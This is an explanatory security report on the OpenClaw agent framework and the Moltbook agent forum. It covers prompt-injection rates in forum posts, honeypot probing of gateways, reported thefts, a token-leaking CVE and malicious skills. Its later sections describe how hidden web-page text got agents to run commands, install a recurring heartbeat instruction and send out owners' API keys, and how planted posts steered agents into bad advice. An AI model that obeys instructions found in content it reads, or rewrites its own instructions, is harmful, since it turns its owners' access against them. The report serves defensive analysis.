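### Approvals, containers and the way out

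An agent that obeyed a post might still have had to ask for approval before running a command. The code review of early February found that, by default, OpenClaw asked before running commands. As of May 2026, OpenClaw's security documentation describes the opposite default when the owner is the only user, with commands running on the host machine without approval prompts unless the owner tightens the settings. The default may have changed between the two dates. Owners could override either default, and nobody seems to have surveyed what they chose.

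The January manual also describes running tools in a sandboxed container as an optional step for safer behaviour. It suggests having a separate agent, without powerful tools, read untrusted text and pass on a summary. This would have kept Moltbook's posts away from the agent that could run commands, although a summary can repeat a false claim.

Such checks can work well. Zhao and colleagues added a filter for incoming text and a second layer that reviewed each action before the agent carried it out. With GPT-5.3-Codex, this defence stopped every attack in their test that would otherwise have succeeded, and it interrupted only 1 percent of 899 harmless actions. The researchers designed it around their own attacks, so it might do worse against new ones. Ordinary owners did not have it in January.

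The last condition, a way to send the stolen data out, was the easiest to meet because an agent needs to send requests over the internet to use Moltbook. Even if the owner's firewall blocked every other website, the agent could have put a stolen key in a post or private message on Moltbook.

### How common were injections on the forum?

Riegler and Gautam's *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026) examined 19,802 posts from 28 to 31 January, when the database was open. It counted 506 prompt injections, or 2.6 percent of the posts. The most active account, with 60 posts, asked agents that read its posts to upvote them and follow another account. An agent needs only its own forum key to do that, so the request could succeed even if the agent ran in a locked container, but the harm would be limited to the forum's rankings.

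A larger sample gave similar results. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) classified 228,684 posts from 28 January to 13 February and found 3,378 malicious ones, or 1.48 percent. These included attempts to steal credentials, attempts to get agents to run commands on their owners' machines, and ordinary cryptocurrency scams that did not target agents. 10a Labs did not measure whether any agent was compromised.

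Other rates differ because the researchers counted different things. *Agents in the Wild* classed only 3.7 percent of the 15,915 attacks it identified as prompt injection, which would be about 1 in 800 of all posts and comments. But most of the other attacks contained commands for Moltbook's own interface, which Riegler and Gautam counted as prompt injection when they appeared in posts. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that 18.4 percent of 39,026 posts contained language that might prompt an agent to act, but that measure also includes harmless technical advice.

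An agent that read a few dozen posts a day would therefore probably have encountered a prompt injection within days, even if no one had edited the database. These rates describe what the forum contained and don't measure how many agents obeyed the injections.

### False advice needs no tool

An edited post could also have done harm without giving the agent any command. In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a private copy of Moltbook and planted false claims in its posts. Some posts recommended a version of a program that had a known security flaw. The agents read the posts during a heartbeat, and the researchers then asked them for advice on the same subject, as an owner might.

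The agents ran the 24 January version of OpenClaw with Claude Haiku 4.5. When a moderator's account made the claim and all the comments agreed, agents with a bold personality gave misleading advice 61 percent of the time, while agents with a sceptical personality did so 17 percent of the time. The comments mattered more than the moderator's name. The effect was much weaker if at least one comment expressed doubt.

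This attack doesn't need the last three conditions in the chain, because the owner carries out the harmful step. Moltbook's database would have suited it well, since Wiz reports that outsiders could write to every table before the repairs. They could presumably have rewritten the doubtful comments too. The experiment favoured the attacker, because the agents were sent straight to the false post and answered the question immediately afterwards. The false claims also didn't carry over into a new session unless the owner had asked the agent to save what it had learned.

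## Is there evidence that outsiders used these openings?

Outsiders were trying to get into OpenClaw gateways by late January 2026, and some very probably succeeded. But nobody seems to have published a case that traces a theft from an open control panel to an identifiable victim, and the people known to have entered such panels were researchers. The only people known to have used Moltbook's open database were researchers and reporters. Many reports claim more, usually because they count an attempt on a decoy, or an address that appears on two lists, as a break-in.

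### Pillar Security's decoy

Fogel and Cohen, whose report appeared on 29 January, set up a decoy that imitated an OpenClaw gateway on its usual port, 18789, and recorded who connected. The first probes came within minutes. One visitor used the name Moltbot, which the program adopted on 27 January, so at least some of the traffic came after the repairs of 26 January.

Some visitors sent prompt injections to manipulate the language model they assumed was behind the gateway. Others bypassed the model and sent requests to the gateway in its own format. The second approach is more dangerous because a gateway that has accepted a visitor returns its configuration file on request, while a model might refuse.

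Fogel and Cohen sort the direct requests into three stages. Visitors first checked that a working OpenClaw gateway was answering. They then listed its agents, conversations, models and attached devices. Finally, they tried to extract something by requesting the configuration file or the chat history, or by trying to run commands. Visitors did not always follow this order. In one session of nine requests, the visitor asked for the configuration in the sixth, before listing the models, skills and scheduled tasks.

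The report lists seven source addresses:

| Share of traffic | What the visitor mostly did |
|---|---|
| 67% | Listed the gateway's contents, especially attached devices, and tried to get credentials |
| 13% | Asked to connect under an outdated version of the protocol, and sent generic requests |
| 9% | Looked around and tested different user roles |
| 6% | Sent malformed or unusual messages |
| 2% | Tried to run commands |
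| 2% | Tested the device-identity check |
| 1% | Connected under the control panel's name, with Chinese language settings |

One address sent two-thirds of the traffic, so the "playbook" that Fogel and Cohen describe may largely be one person's script. They don't give the total number of requests or say how long the decoy ran.

Some of the commands would not have worked on a real gateway. Fogel and Cohen write that every method the visitors probed exists in OpenClaw's code, but they also found that the gateway has no method of the kind used in the attempts to run commands. They think those visitors took a scanner built for a different tool, one that works with Google's Gemini, and added the locations of OpenClaw's files. Other visitors clearly knew the software.

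A decoy cannot show whether its visitors got into anyone's real gateway. Fogel and Cohen suggest that the people requesting the outdated protocol were finding unpatched machines, but the requests show only that they were looking for them. Visitors' motives are also hard to tell from a decoy's records. O'Reilly read configurations and had an agent run commands, and a decoy would have recorded him much as it would a thief. The visitor who connected under the control panel's name may have been using the real panel page, which would presumably connect under that name.

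### Later decoys

Decoys from later in the year recorded much cruder activity. *Scanning for AI Models* (Bruneau, 2026) reports 52 requests to a sensor between 10 March and 13 April, all from one address. The visitor was looking for files in which OpenClaw, Claude Code and other AI tools keep credentials and settings. Those files would be exposed if an owner had left a private folder on a public website, which is a different mistake from leaving a control panel open.

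James Brine's *OpenClaw Dashboard (Global)* (2026) covers a decoy login page on one day, 4 June. The decoy recorded 25 events from seven IP addresses. Of those events, 24 were generic probes, and nobody tried a password. The decoy's web addresses all began with "dashboard", so the visitors may not have been looking for OpenClaw.

According to longform.social, a personal publication, the monitoring company GreyNoise saw 9,993 addresses probing port 18789 on 31 March. Other software also uses that port, and some of the probing may have been research, since Bitsight had scanned the same port every day for its own counts. These sources differ too much from Pillar's decoy to show whether attacks became more or less common after January.

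### Reported break-ins

The security company Intruder made the most direct claim of real break-ins, in early February. In *Clawdbot (Moltbot)*, Marr, an Intruder engineer, writes that the company had confirmed multiple cases in which attackers extracted API keys, e-mail content and system information. Marr doesn't say how many cases there were and gives no victims, dates or logs. These attackers didn't need a control panel, because the owners had connected their agents to X, where strangers got the agents to reveal the information by replying to them. Marr also mentions "compromised instances" at several cloud providers, but gives no details.

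*When OpenClaw, Your AI Personal Assistant, Becomes the Backdoor* (Simonovich, 2026) describes a listing posted on a criminal forum on 22 February. The seller offered control of a computer belonging to the chief executive of a small British automation company for $25,000 in cryptocurrency. The offer included the company's database, the executive's conversations with OpenClaw, a Telegram bot token and API keys for the share-trading service Trading 212. According to the seller, the executive was chatting with the agent while the seller wrote the post.

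The listing may be genuine, but the seller had joined the forum that month and had no reputation there, and Simonovich doesn't report testing the access. How the seller got in is also unknown. The offer included login details for the control panel, which suggests that the panel was locked and that the seller found the details after breaking into the computer some other way.

The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* shows that thieves want provider keys, but the attacker it describes broke into websites through React2Shell, a flaw unrelated to OpenClaw. The attacker's server held credentials from tens of thousands of stolen configuration files, and the attacker was still collecting more in April 2026. Keys for AI services, including Anthropic and OpenAI, were the largest category, and the attacker seems to have been testing which credentials worked. The attacker also used OpenClaw on that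 server to help run the operation.

By late 2026, no owner seems to have publicly traced a fraudulent Anthropic or OpenAI bill to an open control panel. This is only weak evidence that such fraud never happened. An owner who gets an unexpected bill can tell that somebody has the key, but not where they got it. The owner might have published the key by accident, since SecurityScorecard reports that some people uploaded their OpenClaw configuration files to public code repositories. An intruder who had copied the configuration file also had little reason to return to the panel and risk being noticed.

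### Configuration files stolen by ordinary malware

The best-documented criminal theft of OpenClaw data happened through malware on the owner's computer. Hudson Rock, a company that tracks password-stealing programs, reported that one of these programs had copied a victim's OpenClaw files. *OpenClaw Threat Intelligence Report* (Beardslee, 2026) dates the case to 13 February. Hudson Rock's technology chief, Alon Gal, told The Hacker News (2026) that the program was probably a variant of Vidar, which has been available to criminals ready-made since 2018.

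The program took the configuration file, which contained the gateway's token, and a private key that identified the victim's device when it connected to the gateway. It also took the files containing the agent's instructions and memories. The program collected files with promising extensions or folder names, including OpenClaw's, and Hudson Rock found no component written specifically for OpenClaw. Beardslee writes that the makers of several such programs had adapted them to look for OpenClaw's folders, but lists only this one confirmed theft.

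Keeping the gateway on loopback would not have prevented the theft, because the malware was already running on the victim's machine. But if the gateway was reachable from the internet, someone with the stolen token could have logged in to an otherwise properly locked panel. Hudson Rock doesn't report that anyone did so.

Criminals also exploited OpenClaw's popularity. In March, Intel 471 documented a fake OpenClaw website with installation instructions to paste in a command that installed another password stealer. These scams harmed people who wanted OpenClaw, whether or not they had exposed a control panel.

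### What "correlated with prior breach activity" meant

SecurityScorecard's original figure was 549 instances that "correlated with prior breach activity". The correlation concerns only the organisation hosting the machine, but SiliconANGLE took it to mean that some of the systems "had already been compromised", a reading that SecurityScorecard's own summary encourages.

An OpenClaw instance can correlate with a breach that happened on other machines before OpenClaw existed. For example, a hosting company might have lost its customer list in 2023, and someone might have rented a server from it in January 2026 and installed OpenClaw. Attackers could have got in through OpenClaw only if the breach came after the installation, and many of these installations were just days or weeks old.

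The measure also depends heavily on a few large hosts. SecurityScorecard found that Alibaba Cloud hosted 45 percent of the instances, so linking one breach record to that company could add almost half of all instances to the total. A link like this may explain part of the jump from 549 to 53,300.

A more useful study would count only the breaches that followed an installation, and compare exposed OpenClaw servers with similar servers at the same hosts. SecurityScorecard published no such comparison. It linked some addresses to state-backed hacking groups, including Russia's APT28, but described this as "an intelligence signal, not proof of direct operation". Databases can keep a rented address's history after it passes to another customer.

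### A botnet, and 30,000 supposed victims

DataDome's *How Threat Actors Turned OpenClaw Into a Scraping Botnet* claims that criminals hijacked exposed servers and used them to copy data from travel and shopping sites. DataDome, which sells protection against automated traffic, took the addresses of OpenClaw instances from internet scans and looked for them in its customers' traffic.

A match shows that automated traffic came from a machine with OpenClaw on it, but many owners install OpenClaw to browse the web for them. An owner whose agent checks hotel prices every hour could appear in this data as part of a botnet. Some of the traffic was clearly hostile, such as attempts to take over customers' accounts, but the person who rented the server may have been behind it. DataDome notes that cheap OpenClaw servers appeal to attackers who want disposable machines. Evidence from the servers, such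 as the same malware on many of them, would make the case that outsiders broke in much stronger.

The idea is plausible enough. Turner, of SecurityScorecard, predicted in February that somebody would try to build a botnet from exposed instances.

Other reports turned Cruz's count of 30,000 exposed instances into a count of victims. Cheek (2026), in *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups*, mentions "over 30,000 exposed instances" and "confirmed malicious activity" in the same sentence. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw exploits spark a major security alert* then reports more than 30,000 compromised installations, and Simonovich lists the same number as "actively compromised", citing Bitsight. Cruz's evidence of attacks was a quotation from Fogel and Cohen about their decoy. Cheek describes real criminal campaigns in some detail, but they spread malware through skills. For evidence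 of attacks on exposed panels, Cheek also relies on other researchers' decoys.

A summary labelled as AI-generated in the OECD's *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches* (2026) says that researchers "confirmed active exploitation" in several countries. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* covers CVE-2026-25253, the flaw that works through a malicious link, and says there was "no confirmed widespread exploitation".

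### Did anyone else copy Moltbook's database?

O'Reilly, reporters at 404 Media and the team at Wiz all used Moltbook's open database before the last repair. Wiz says it deleted the data it had accessed. The AI Incident Database's entry, *Moltbook Database Exposure Allegedly Revealed Users' Private Communications and API Authentication Tokens*, describes Wiz's access but no hostile use.

SiliconANGLE's *AI agent social network Moltbook left millions of credentials publicly exposed* (2026) says there was no evidence that anyone exploited the data before the fix. The article doesn't say who looked for such evidence, or where.

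Request logs would be the best way to find out who took the forum keys, because copying a database doesn't change it. Neither Moltbook nor Wiz appears to have published any. Every visitor's browser sent the same publishable key, so the key alone would not identify an intruder. But requests for other agents' forum keys or the whole table of owners should stand out, because an ordinary visitor's browser didn't need to make them. Moltbook or Supabase could look for such requests if either still has the logs.

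Edits might be easier to find, because someone could compare the posts with a backup or with copies researchers had downloaded earlier. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison either. Wiz wrote that because outsiders could change data, the integrity of all posts, votes and karma scores from that period was in question.

Someone besides Wiz and O'Reilly probably found the database. Wiz got in within three minutes, according to the AI Incident Database, and O'Reilly found the same fault independently at about the same time. The forum was famous by then, and many programmers must have been looking at how it worked. It is much less clear whether anyone copied all the keys or used them. No public report of stolen forum keys on sale has emerged, but they would have been worth little when anyone could register new agents for free.

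### How much theft from control panels is likely?

O'Reilly's visits showed that strangers could get in and read credentials, and Pillar's decoy recorded people trying to do the same. If about a tenth of the panels were open in early February, anyone who sent the right request could have taken provider keys from a few thousand machines. It is hard to believe that no owner lost a key, because every hostile visitor would have had to miss all of those machines or find one and leave the keys alone. The number of victims could be a few dozen or a few thousand, and the published evidence doesn't narrow it down.

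## What do the leaks mean for reading the forum's posts as evidence about AI?

A Moltbook post on its own is poor evidence of what an AI agent thinks or intends. Readers can't tell whether a model wrote it or who gave the model its instructions, and someone else could have changed any post made before 1 February 2026. The posts can still show something about how agents behave, as long as the argument doesn't depend on knowing who wrote each one.

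In the forum's first week, many people took the posts at face value. Agents seemed to be discussing their own consciousness, planning to overthrow humans and founding a religion, Crustafarianism, with five tenets and a "Book of Molt". A science website said in a headline that a social network for AI "threatens a 'total purge' of humanity" (Fortune, 2026). Elon Musk saw the forum as the early stages of the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. Karpathy was also impressed at first, but Huamani reports that he later called the forum a "dumpster fire".

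Hostile posts were rare. Li searched for anti-human phrases and found them in 0.43 percent of posts from before the forum's shutdown. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) covers 232,000 posts from 27 January to 7 February, and the software used in the study rated anger as the main emotion in only 63 of them.

### No check on who was posting

Moltbook had no way to verify whether a poster was an agent or a person with a script. Wiz showed that anyone could submit a post through an ordinary web request and have it appear as an agent's. So a post's presence on Moltbook doesn't show that a model wrote it.

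The leaks don't show that people typed most of the posts, and some posts came too fast for a person to have typed them. *Autoreflection* (2026), a study that treats one agent's posts as evidence of its reasoning, cites that agent's replies to three other accounts, timestamped 05:46:03 and 05:46:04 on 31 January. A program almost certainly sent them, although a person could have prepared the text. The agent also wrote that a team of six agents had designed a new language, but the post alone doesn't show that the team existed.

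Even a perfect test for AI authorship would not show how much an owner had influenced a post. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told Huamani that the forum was probably a mix of human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on topics a person had chosen. If an owner asks for a manifesto against humanity, the model may write every word, but the post mainly shows that the model will comply with such a request. An owner may also get such a post without asking for it. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, pointed out that models have learned from Reddit and science fiction, so an agent told only to post something will tend to combine the two.

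The database repair did not address this. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 25 February Moltbook introduced a maths puzzle for new posts. *When Agents Talk* notes that people could get past the site's CAPTCHA by hand or with a language model.

### 17,000 owners and 1.5 million agents

Wiz's database figures work out to an average of about 88 registered agents per owner, though probably few owners had close to that many. There was no limit on how fast anyone could register more. If the total of 1.5 million agents includes the million accounts that Nagli's agent registered, the rest average about 29 per owner. The total may also include many agents that no owner had confirmed.

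*MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset of links between accounts, found one X handle connected to 2,328 agents. The next-largest handle had four.

*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 20,894 of roughly 1.6 million registered agents, or 1.3 percent, had posted by 2 February. That is about 1.2 posting agents for each owner in the database, so the forum's visible activity probably did not come from 17,000 people with 88 posting bots each.

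The number of people may still be lower than the number of owners. Li found that 31 percent of the X accounts behind the agents had no followers, which suggests that people created some of them just for Moltbook.

These figures undermine claims about a society of 1.5 million AIs. They also make it risky to treat agents as independent sources, because fifty agents with the same owner and instructions may amount to one observation. The figures don't show who wrote any particular post, and one person can run several agents that each choose their own words.

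A few accounts could also write a large share of the forum's comments after the repair. Li found that four accounts wrote 32 percent of the comments collected in the first part of the study, nearly all on 5 February.

### Posts from before the repair

Until the repair, anyone could post as any agent or change any post, vote or score. The most famous material appeared before the repair. Li dates the first posts about consciousness to 28 January, Crustafarianism to 29 January and hostility to humans to 30 January.

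The open database does not prove that anyone forged posts, and the only publicly confirmed changes were tests by researchers and reporters. Most hoaxers did not need the database, since they could register a new agent and post whatever they liked. Tampering was mainly useful for posting under a well-known agent's name or rewriting a post that was already popular.

The karma scores look more suspicious. A sample record that Wiz published shows an agent with 502,223 karma points and 18 followers. In data up to 9 March, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the agent with the most karma, about 235,000 points, had written only four posts. Karma had almost no relation to how active an agent was. Someone may have edited the scores, or votes from mass-registered accounts may have inflated them. Either way, a high score is weak evidence that other agents liked a post.

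Someone could have altered a 29 January post on 31 January, and a researcher who downloaded it a week later would have the altered version, so a post's date alone doesn't show that its text is original. A copy saved on the 29th would at least rule out later changes.

According to Li, Stewart traced several viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on Moltbook. Some of the screenshots with no matching post may be fakes, but an outsider could also have overwritten a real post while the database was open.

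This problem doesn't affect posts written after the repair, unless a thief kept using a copied forum key that Moltbook hadn't yet replaced. Li writes, without giving a source, that Moltbook reset all the keys when it restarted on 3 February.

### Can timing show who was in charge?

Li tried to separate human-directed from self-directed agents by the timing of their posts. Moltbook's instructions told agents to check in at set intervals, so Li expected an agent left alone to post regularly and a person's prompts to break the rhythm. To measure this, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an author's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a score of about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give a score above 1. Li classed authors below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

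In data up to 10 February, Li's method classified 15.3 percent of the 9,838 authors with at least five posts as autonomous and 54.8 percent as human-influenced, with the rest in between. The other 82 percent of authors had posted too little to classify, and Li had no posts of known origin to test the method on.

The forum's shutdown could have badly distorted the result. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, with 20 such gaps and one of 44 hours while the site is down. Its score is about 1.4, so it counts as human-influenced even though no human intervened. Li describes removing gaps shorter than a second but doesn't mention removing the gap caused by the shutdown. The autonomous share was much higher in shorter periods after the restart, at 47.9 percent for 3 to 6 February and 39.3 percent for 7 to 10 February.

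Moltbook also changed its check-in interval from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues. An agent that followed both instructions would have looked less regular. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 busiest long-running agents, even though many acted less than a minute apart and were plainly automated. This shows that irregular timing doesn't necessarily mean a person was involved, but it doesn't directly test Li's method, because their analysis included comments, which Li left out.

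Li's main check on the method was the restart after the shutdown. In the first six hours, 87.7 percent of the agents that posted had irregular timing. Li takes this to mean that human-operated agents came back first, but elsewhere in the study writes that the regular agents resumed before the human operators did. The first version of the study reported that the timing results agreed with signs in the posts' content and ownership, but the later version, with more data, found no association.

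The study's best-known finding is that none of six viral themes began with a clearly autonomous agent, but Li could classify only four of the six first posters. Since about 15 percent of classifiable authors were autonomous, four picked at random would include no autonomous authors about half the time.

Li also cites the themes' decline after the restart as evidence that they depended on people, but a decline doesn't distinguish human prompting from other causes. Posts about consciousness fell from 10.2 to 4.0 percent, but the phrase "my human", which Li attributes to Moltbook's own suggestions, fell even more steeply, from 17.2 to 4.4 percent.

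### Evidence from the text and the owners

Propensity Labs' *Humans on Moltbook* examined the 1,000 most popular posts and judged that humans probably wrote two-thirds of them. It gave each post a score based 70 percent on a language model's assessment of the writing and 30 percent on statistics such as variation in sentence length. Of 93 posts the group had flagged as power-seeking, it judged that humans probably wrote 54, which leaves 39 that may have come from models.

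*We Analyzed 134 Moltbook Posts*, by GPTZero, which sells AI-text detection, found mostly AI writing, but the few human posts drew an outsized share of the conversation. The two results are compatible if human posts were rare overall but common among the top posts. Both depend on guessing authorship from style, and neither method can show whether an owner asked a model for the post.

Luo and colleagues compared the posts of 10,659 agents with their owners' posts on X, using 43 features of topic, values, emotion and style. Agents resembled their own owners slightly but consistently. The median correlation across all features was 0.07, and the correlation for talk of cryptocurrency was 0.17. The resemblance also appeared among agents whose owners had left the public profile blank.

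The researchers think agents picked up these traits through everyday use, but they could not see the agents' private configuration files or conversations with owners, so owners may have deliberately instructed the agents to act this way. The researchers also rely on Moltbook's documentation for the claim that people could not post directly, but Wiz had shown that claim to be wrong. Some of the resemblance may come from owners who wrote the posts themselves.

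None of the following studies appears to set aside posts from before the repair as possibly altered:

| Study | Data period in 2026 | How it treats the exposure period |
|---|---|---|
| Li | 27 January to 10 February | Compares posts before and after the shutdown to see what depended on people |
| Luo and colleagues | 27 January to 2 February | One sample, mostly from before the repair |
| Brach and colleagues | 27 January to 7 February | One dataset |
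| *When Agents Talk* | 28 January to 13 February | One dataset |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January to 9 March | Compares periods around changes to Moltbook's instructions, not around the repair |

### People operating bots, or behaviour worth studying?

Wiz concluded that the forum was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". George Chalhoub, a professor at University College London, told Nolan that the spectacle was "mostly performative" and that some of it was faked. There is a good case for this view. People created the accounts, gave many agents their personalities, and could tell them what to post. Brach and colleagues also cite a finding that activity peaked during American and European business hours. This suggests that people often prompted the activity, though it could also mean that many agents ran on laptops that were off at night.

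An owner can operate a bot without choosing its words. *When Agents Talk* says that owners' files set an agent's beliefs, tone and posting rules, but it still concludes that the resulting behaviour "cannot be reduced to simple human activity", because agents go on to respond to one another. The paper studies malicious posts, and a harmful instruction poses the same risk to an agent that reads it whether a person or a bot wrote it.

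*Moltbook: After The First Weekend*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that the behaviour can be real even if it is role-play. If a model pretends to write a program and the program works, the model has written a program. The argument is convincing for actions, such as running a command or leaking a secret. It is much weaker for claims about inner life, because a model can write a persuasive account of being conscious without being conscious.

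Some of the better evidence about the agents comes from changes to their instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to compare activity before and after six changes. Around 1 March, for example, a new version told agents not to post just because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48 percent. The size of the effect is uncertain because activity was already volatile and there were only four days of data after the change. A flattering tone and similar vocabulary persisted through all six changes, and the researchers attribute both to the models. Five of the changes came after the repair, and the comparison doesn't require knowing who wrote each post.

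Researchers can also limit their claims to what the data support. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) acknowledges that it did not check whether the accounts were non-human and confines its findings to "agent-like" text.

### What a usable record would need

To treat a post as evidence about a model, a researcher would need a log of how the agent produced it. The log should include:

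- the exact model and its settings;
- the full prompt, including the owner's instructions, saved memories and any forum posts the agent had just read;
- the tools available and each action the agent took;
- the text the model returned, to compare with the published post.

Moltbook would also have to keep its own records of who submitted each post, every edit and each vote. Digital signatures could reveal changes to those records, but not whether a person had written the text before an agent signed it. Logs from the model company could help confirm that the model had produced the text.

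A researcher with the full prompt could run the same model many times, with and without the owner's instructions. The post would be little evidence of the model's own tendencies if the model wrote about overthrowing humanity only when the owner had asked for drama, but doing so in most runs without such a request would be evidence of them.

Such logs would be hard to publish because the private prompts in them would probably contain far more personal details about owners than the public posts do. Luo and colleagues found apparent personal details about owners, most often about their work, in the public posts of 34.6 percent of the agents they studied.

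## Where did the real attack surface lie?

An attack surface is the set of points where an outsider can affect a system. OpenClaw's included the control panel, every skill an owner installed, every link the owner clicked, and every message or web page the agent read. An owner could keep the panel off the internet and still lose control of the machine. Most of the known ways in were ordinary software mistakes, and the damage an attacker could do depended mainly on what the owner had allowed the agent to do.

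### Three views of the danger

In response to dramatic stories about agents organising themselves on Moltbook, SecurityScorecard wrote in February that the immediate risk was "not autonomy, but access and exposed infrastructure". On this view, an exposed OpenClaw server is dangerous for the same reason as any other server an intruder can get into, except that one break-in gives the intruder everything the agent can use. Turner compared installing OpenClaw to hiring somebody and giving them access to all the data on the machine.

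O'Reilly put more emphasis on how old the mistakes were. He told 404 Media that misconfigured logins and exposed administration pages are "as old as the web itself", and that agents make them more damaging because an agent is useful only if it has access to things. But he also thought agents lacked an equivalent of the browser's same-origin policy, which stops one website's page from reading another site's data. He said that browser security took decades to mature, and that nobody has yet worked out what the corresponding rule for agents should be.

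MITRE made the strongest claim, writing that systems like OpenClaw introduce "entirely new exploit execution paths" that traditional security models don't cover. The main reason is prompt injection, in which the agent can treat any text it reads as an instruction. But MITRE overstates how new its findings are, because it reports seven techniques "unique to OpenClaw" and then adds that all of them had already been demonstrated or used elsewhere.

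Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) argue more carefully for the same view in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*. They add a stage called context manipulation to the usual stages of a break-in, such as getting in, running code and stealing credentials. In this stage, the attacker changes the information the model relies on. The attacker doesn't have to run any code or get past a check at this stage, because the agent makes the harmful request itself, with its own permissions.

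The three views overlap more than they appear to. SecurityScorecard's *What Are Moltbot and Moltbook* makes MITRE's point in plainer words, warning that web pages, chats and e-mails from strangers can all steer an agent. It gives the example of an e-mail telling the agent to transfer its owner's Bitcoin.

Commercial interest may explain some of the difference in emphasis. SecurityScorecard sells security ratings and data on exposed systems, and its post directs readers to its dashboard and data feeds. HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI models, found that OpenClaw relied too much on the model, and it recommended guardrails. Both companies published evidence that others could check, but each found the main problem in the area its own products cover. MITRE is a non-profit, while O'Reilly works for a security firm and later helped build one of OpenClaw's defences.

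Attacks that needed no exposed panel are a good test of these views, because exposed infrastructure can't explain them.

### A link that worked even on loopback

The flaw CVE-2026-25253 let an attacker take over an OpenClaw installation when the owner clicked a malicious link. The control panel took a gateway address from the link without checking it, then sent the owner's stored token to that address. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the attacker could use the token to change the owner's settings, including the sandbox and the rules for tools, and then run commands on the machine.

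Binding the panel to loopback did not prevent the token leak, because the owner's browser made the outgoing connection that leaked it. An owner who had followed all the advice about keeping the panel off the internet was still vulnerable.

GitLab rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10. Version 2026.1.29 fixed it shortly before NIST published the official US record, *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), on 1 February. In HiddenLayer's 3 February report, *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*, McCauley, Schulz and colleagues (2026) matched the panels' program files to versions and estimated that about a third of exposed servers still lacked the fix. This estimate is hard to reconcile with Hunt.io's page titles from the same day, which suggest that about 90 percent lacked it.

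HiddenLayer's report also treats the flaw as an example of the risk of exposing gateways to the internet, which is misleading because the attack didn't require an exposed gateway. The flaw fits O'Reilly's view best, because trusting an address supplied in a link is an old web mistake and the language model played no part in the attack. The agent's access made the result much worse than that of a stolen login to an ordinary website.

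Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* describes a second way for a website to take over a gateway on loopback. A page open in the owner's browser could guess the gateway's password hundreds of times a second, because the gateway did not limit attempts from its own machine. After a correct guess, the gateway also approved the new device without asking the owner. The same trust in local connections had caused the reverse-proxy fault.

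Password strength mattered a great deal here. At 300 guesses a second, an attacker could try a list of 100,000 common passwords in under six minutes, but would have no realistic chance of guessing a long random token. CVE-2026-25253 leaked the token itself, so using a strong token did not protect against it.

### A skill that owners installed themselves

O'Reilly advertised a test skill, "What Would Elon Do", as a way to make decisions like Elon Musk. Anyone who used it saw a message that they had been harmlessly hacked. By O'Reilly's count, 16 developers in seven countries ran it within eight hours.

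O'Reilly faked the 4,000 downloads that MITRE's summary says the skill achieved within an hour, so the 16 developers are the better measure of how many people the test reached. That's a small number, but they had no reason to trust the skill apart from its description and the fake download count.

A firewall or a locked panel would not have protected users who installed a poisoned skill, because they fetched the package themselves. Poisoned packages are an old problem in software catalogues, as O'Reilly pointed out. The newer risk is that a skill can do harm through instructions in ordinary English that the agent follows. According to MITRE, such a skill doesn't need to break the system because it can instruct the system to compromise itself. A scanner that looks only for malicious code could miss those instructions.

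Criminals used malicious skills to attack OpenClaw users. McCauley and colleagues report that several skills in the catalogue told OpenClaw to download Atomic Stealer, a program that steals passwords and other data from Macs. No comparable public case links a theft to an open control panel.

Steinberger and O'Reilly then worked with VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, to scan every published skill. According to VentureBeat's *OpenClaw can bypass your EDR DLP and IAM*, the scanner blocks packages already known to be malicious. OpenClaw's blog later announced a scanner from NVIDIA that looks for hidden instructions, and another from Tencent. Malicious skills were still turning up on 25 June, when Fadilpašić (2026), in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, reported a new batch that included two password stealers for Macs.

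### A web page that kept hold of an agent

HiddenLayer's demonstration began with an owner asking OpenClaw to summarise a web page. Hidden text on the page got the model to run a command that fetched the researchers' script. The script planted a heartbeat note that sent the agent to their server every 30 minutes by default for new tasks. The researchers then used those tasks to copy the owner's API keys.

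OpenClaw loads the heartbeat note into every new conversation, so closing the chat would not have ended the attack. A single visit to a hostile page could change how the agent behaved in later conversations unrelated to the page.

Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* reports a similar result obtained by a different method. Text the agent read made it add a chat connection controlled by the attacker, who could then give it orders directly. The attacker could also change the file that describes the agent's character and use scheduled tasks to reinforce the change.

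These demonstrations support MITRE's view better than the link or the panel does. The owner had not exposed anything to the internet or installed anything suspicious, and asking for a summary is a normal use of such an agent. The attack worked because the model treated part of the page as an instruction.

Even so, ordinary design choices turned the model's mistake into a takeover. In HiddenLayer's test, the command tool ran without a sandbox or an approval prompt, the keys were unencrypted, and the agent could rewrite its own instructions. HiddenLayer writes that OpenClaw never asked for approval before using a tool. This conflicts with the early February code review, perhaps because the two examined different versions or settings.

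McCauley and colleagues conclude that OpenClaw failed because its design treated security as optional, and that agents are not inherently insecure. One of their proposals borrows an old rule from operating systems, that a program should not be able to rewrite its own instructions while it runs. For OpenClaw, this would mean preventing the agent from changing its instruction files without the owner's approval.

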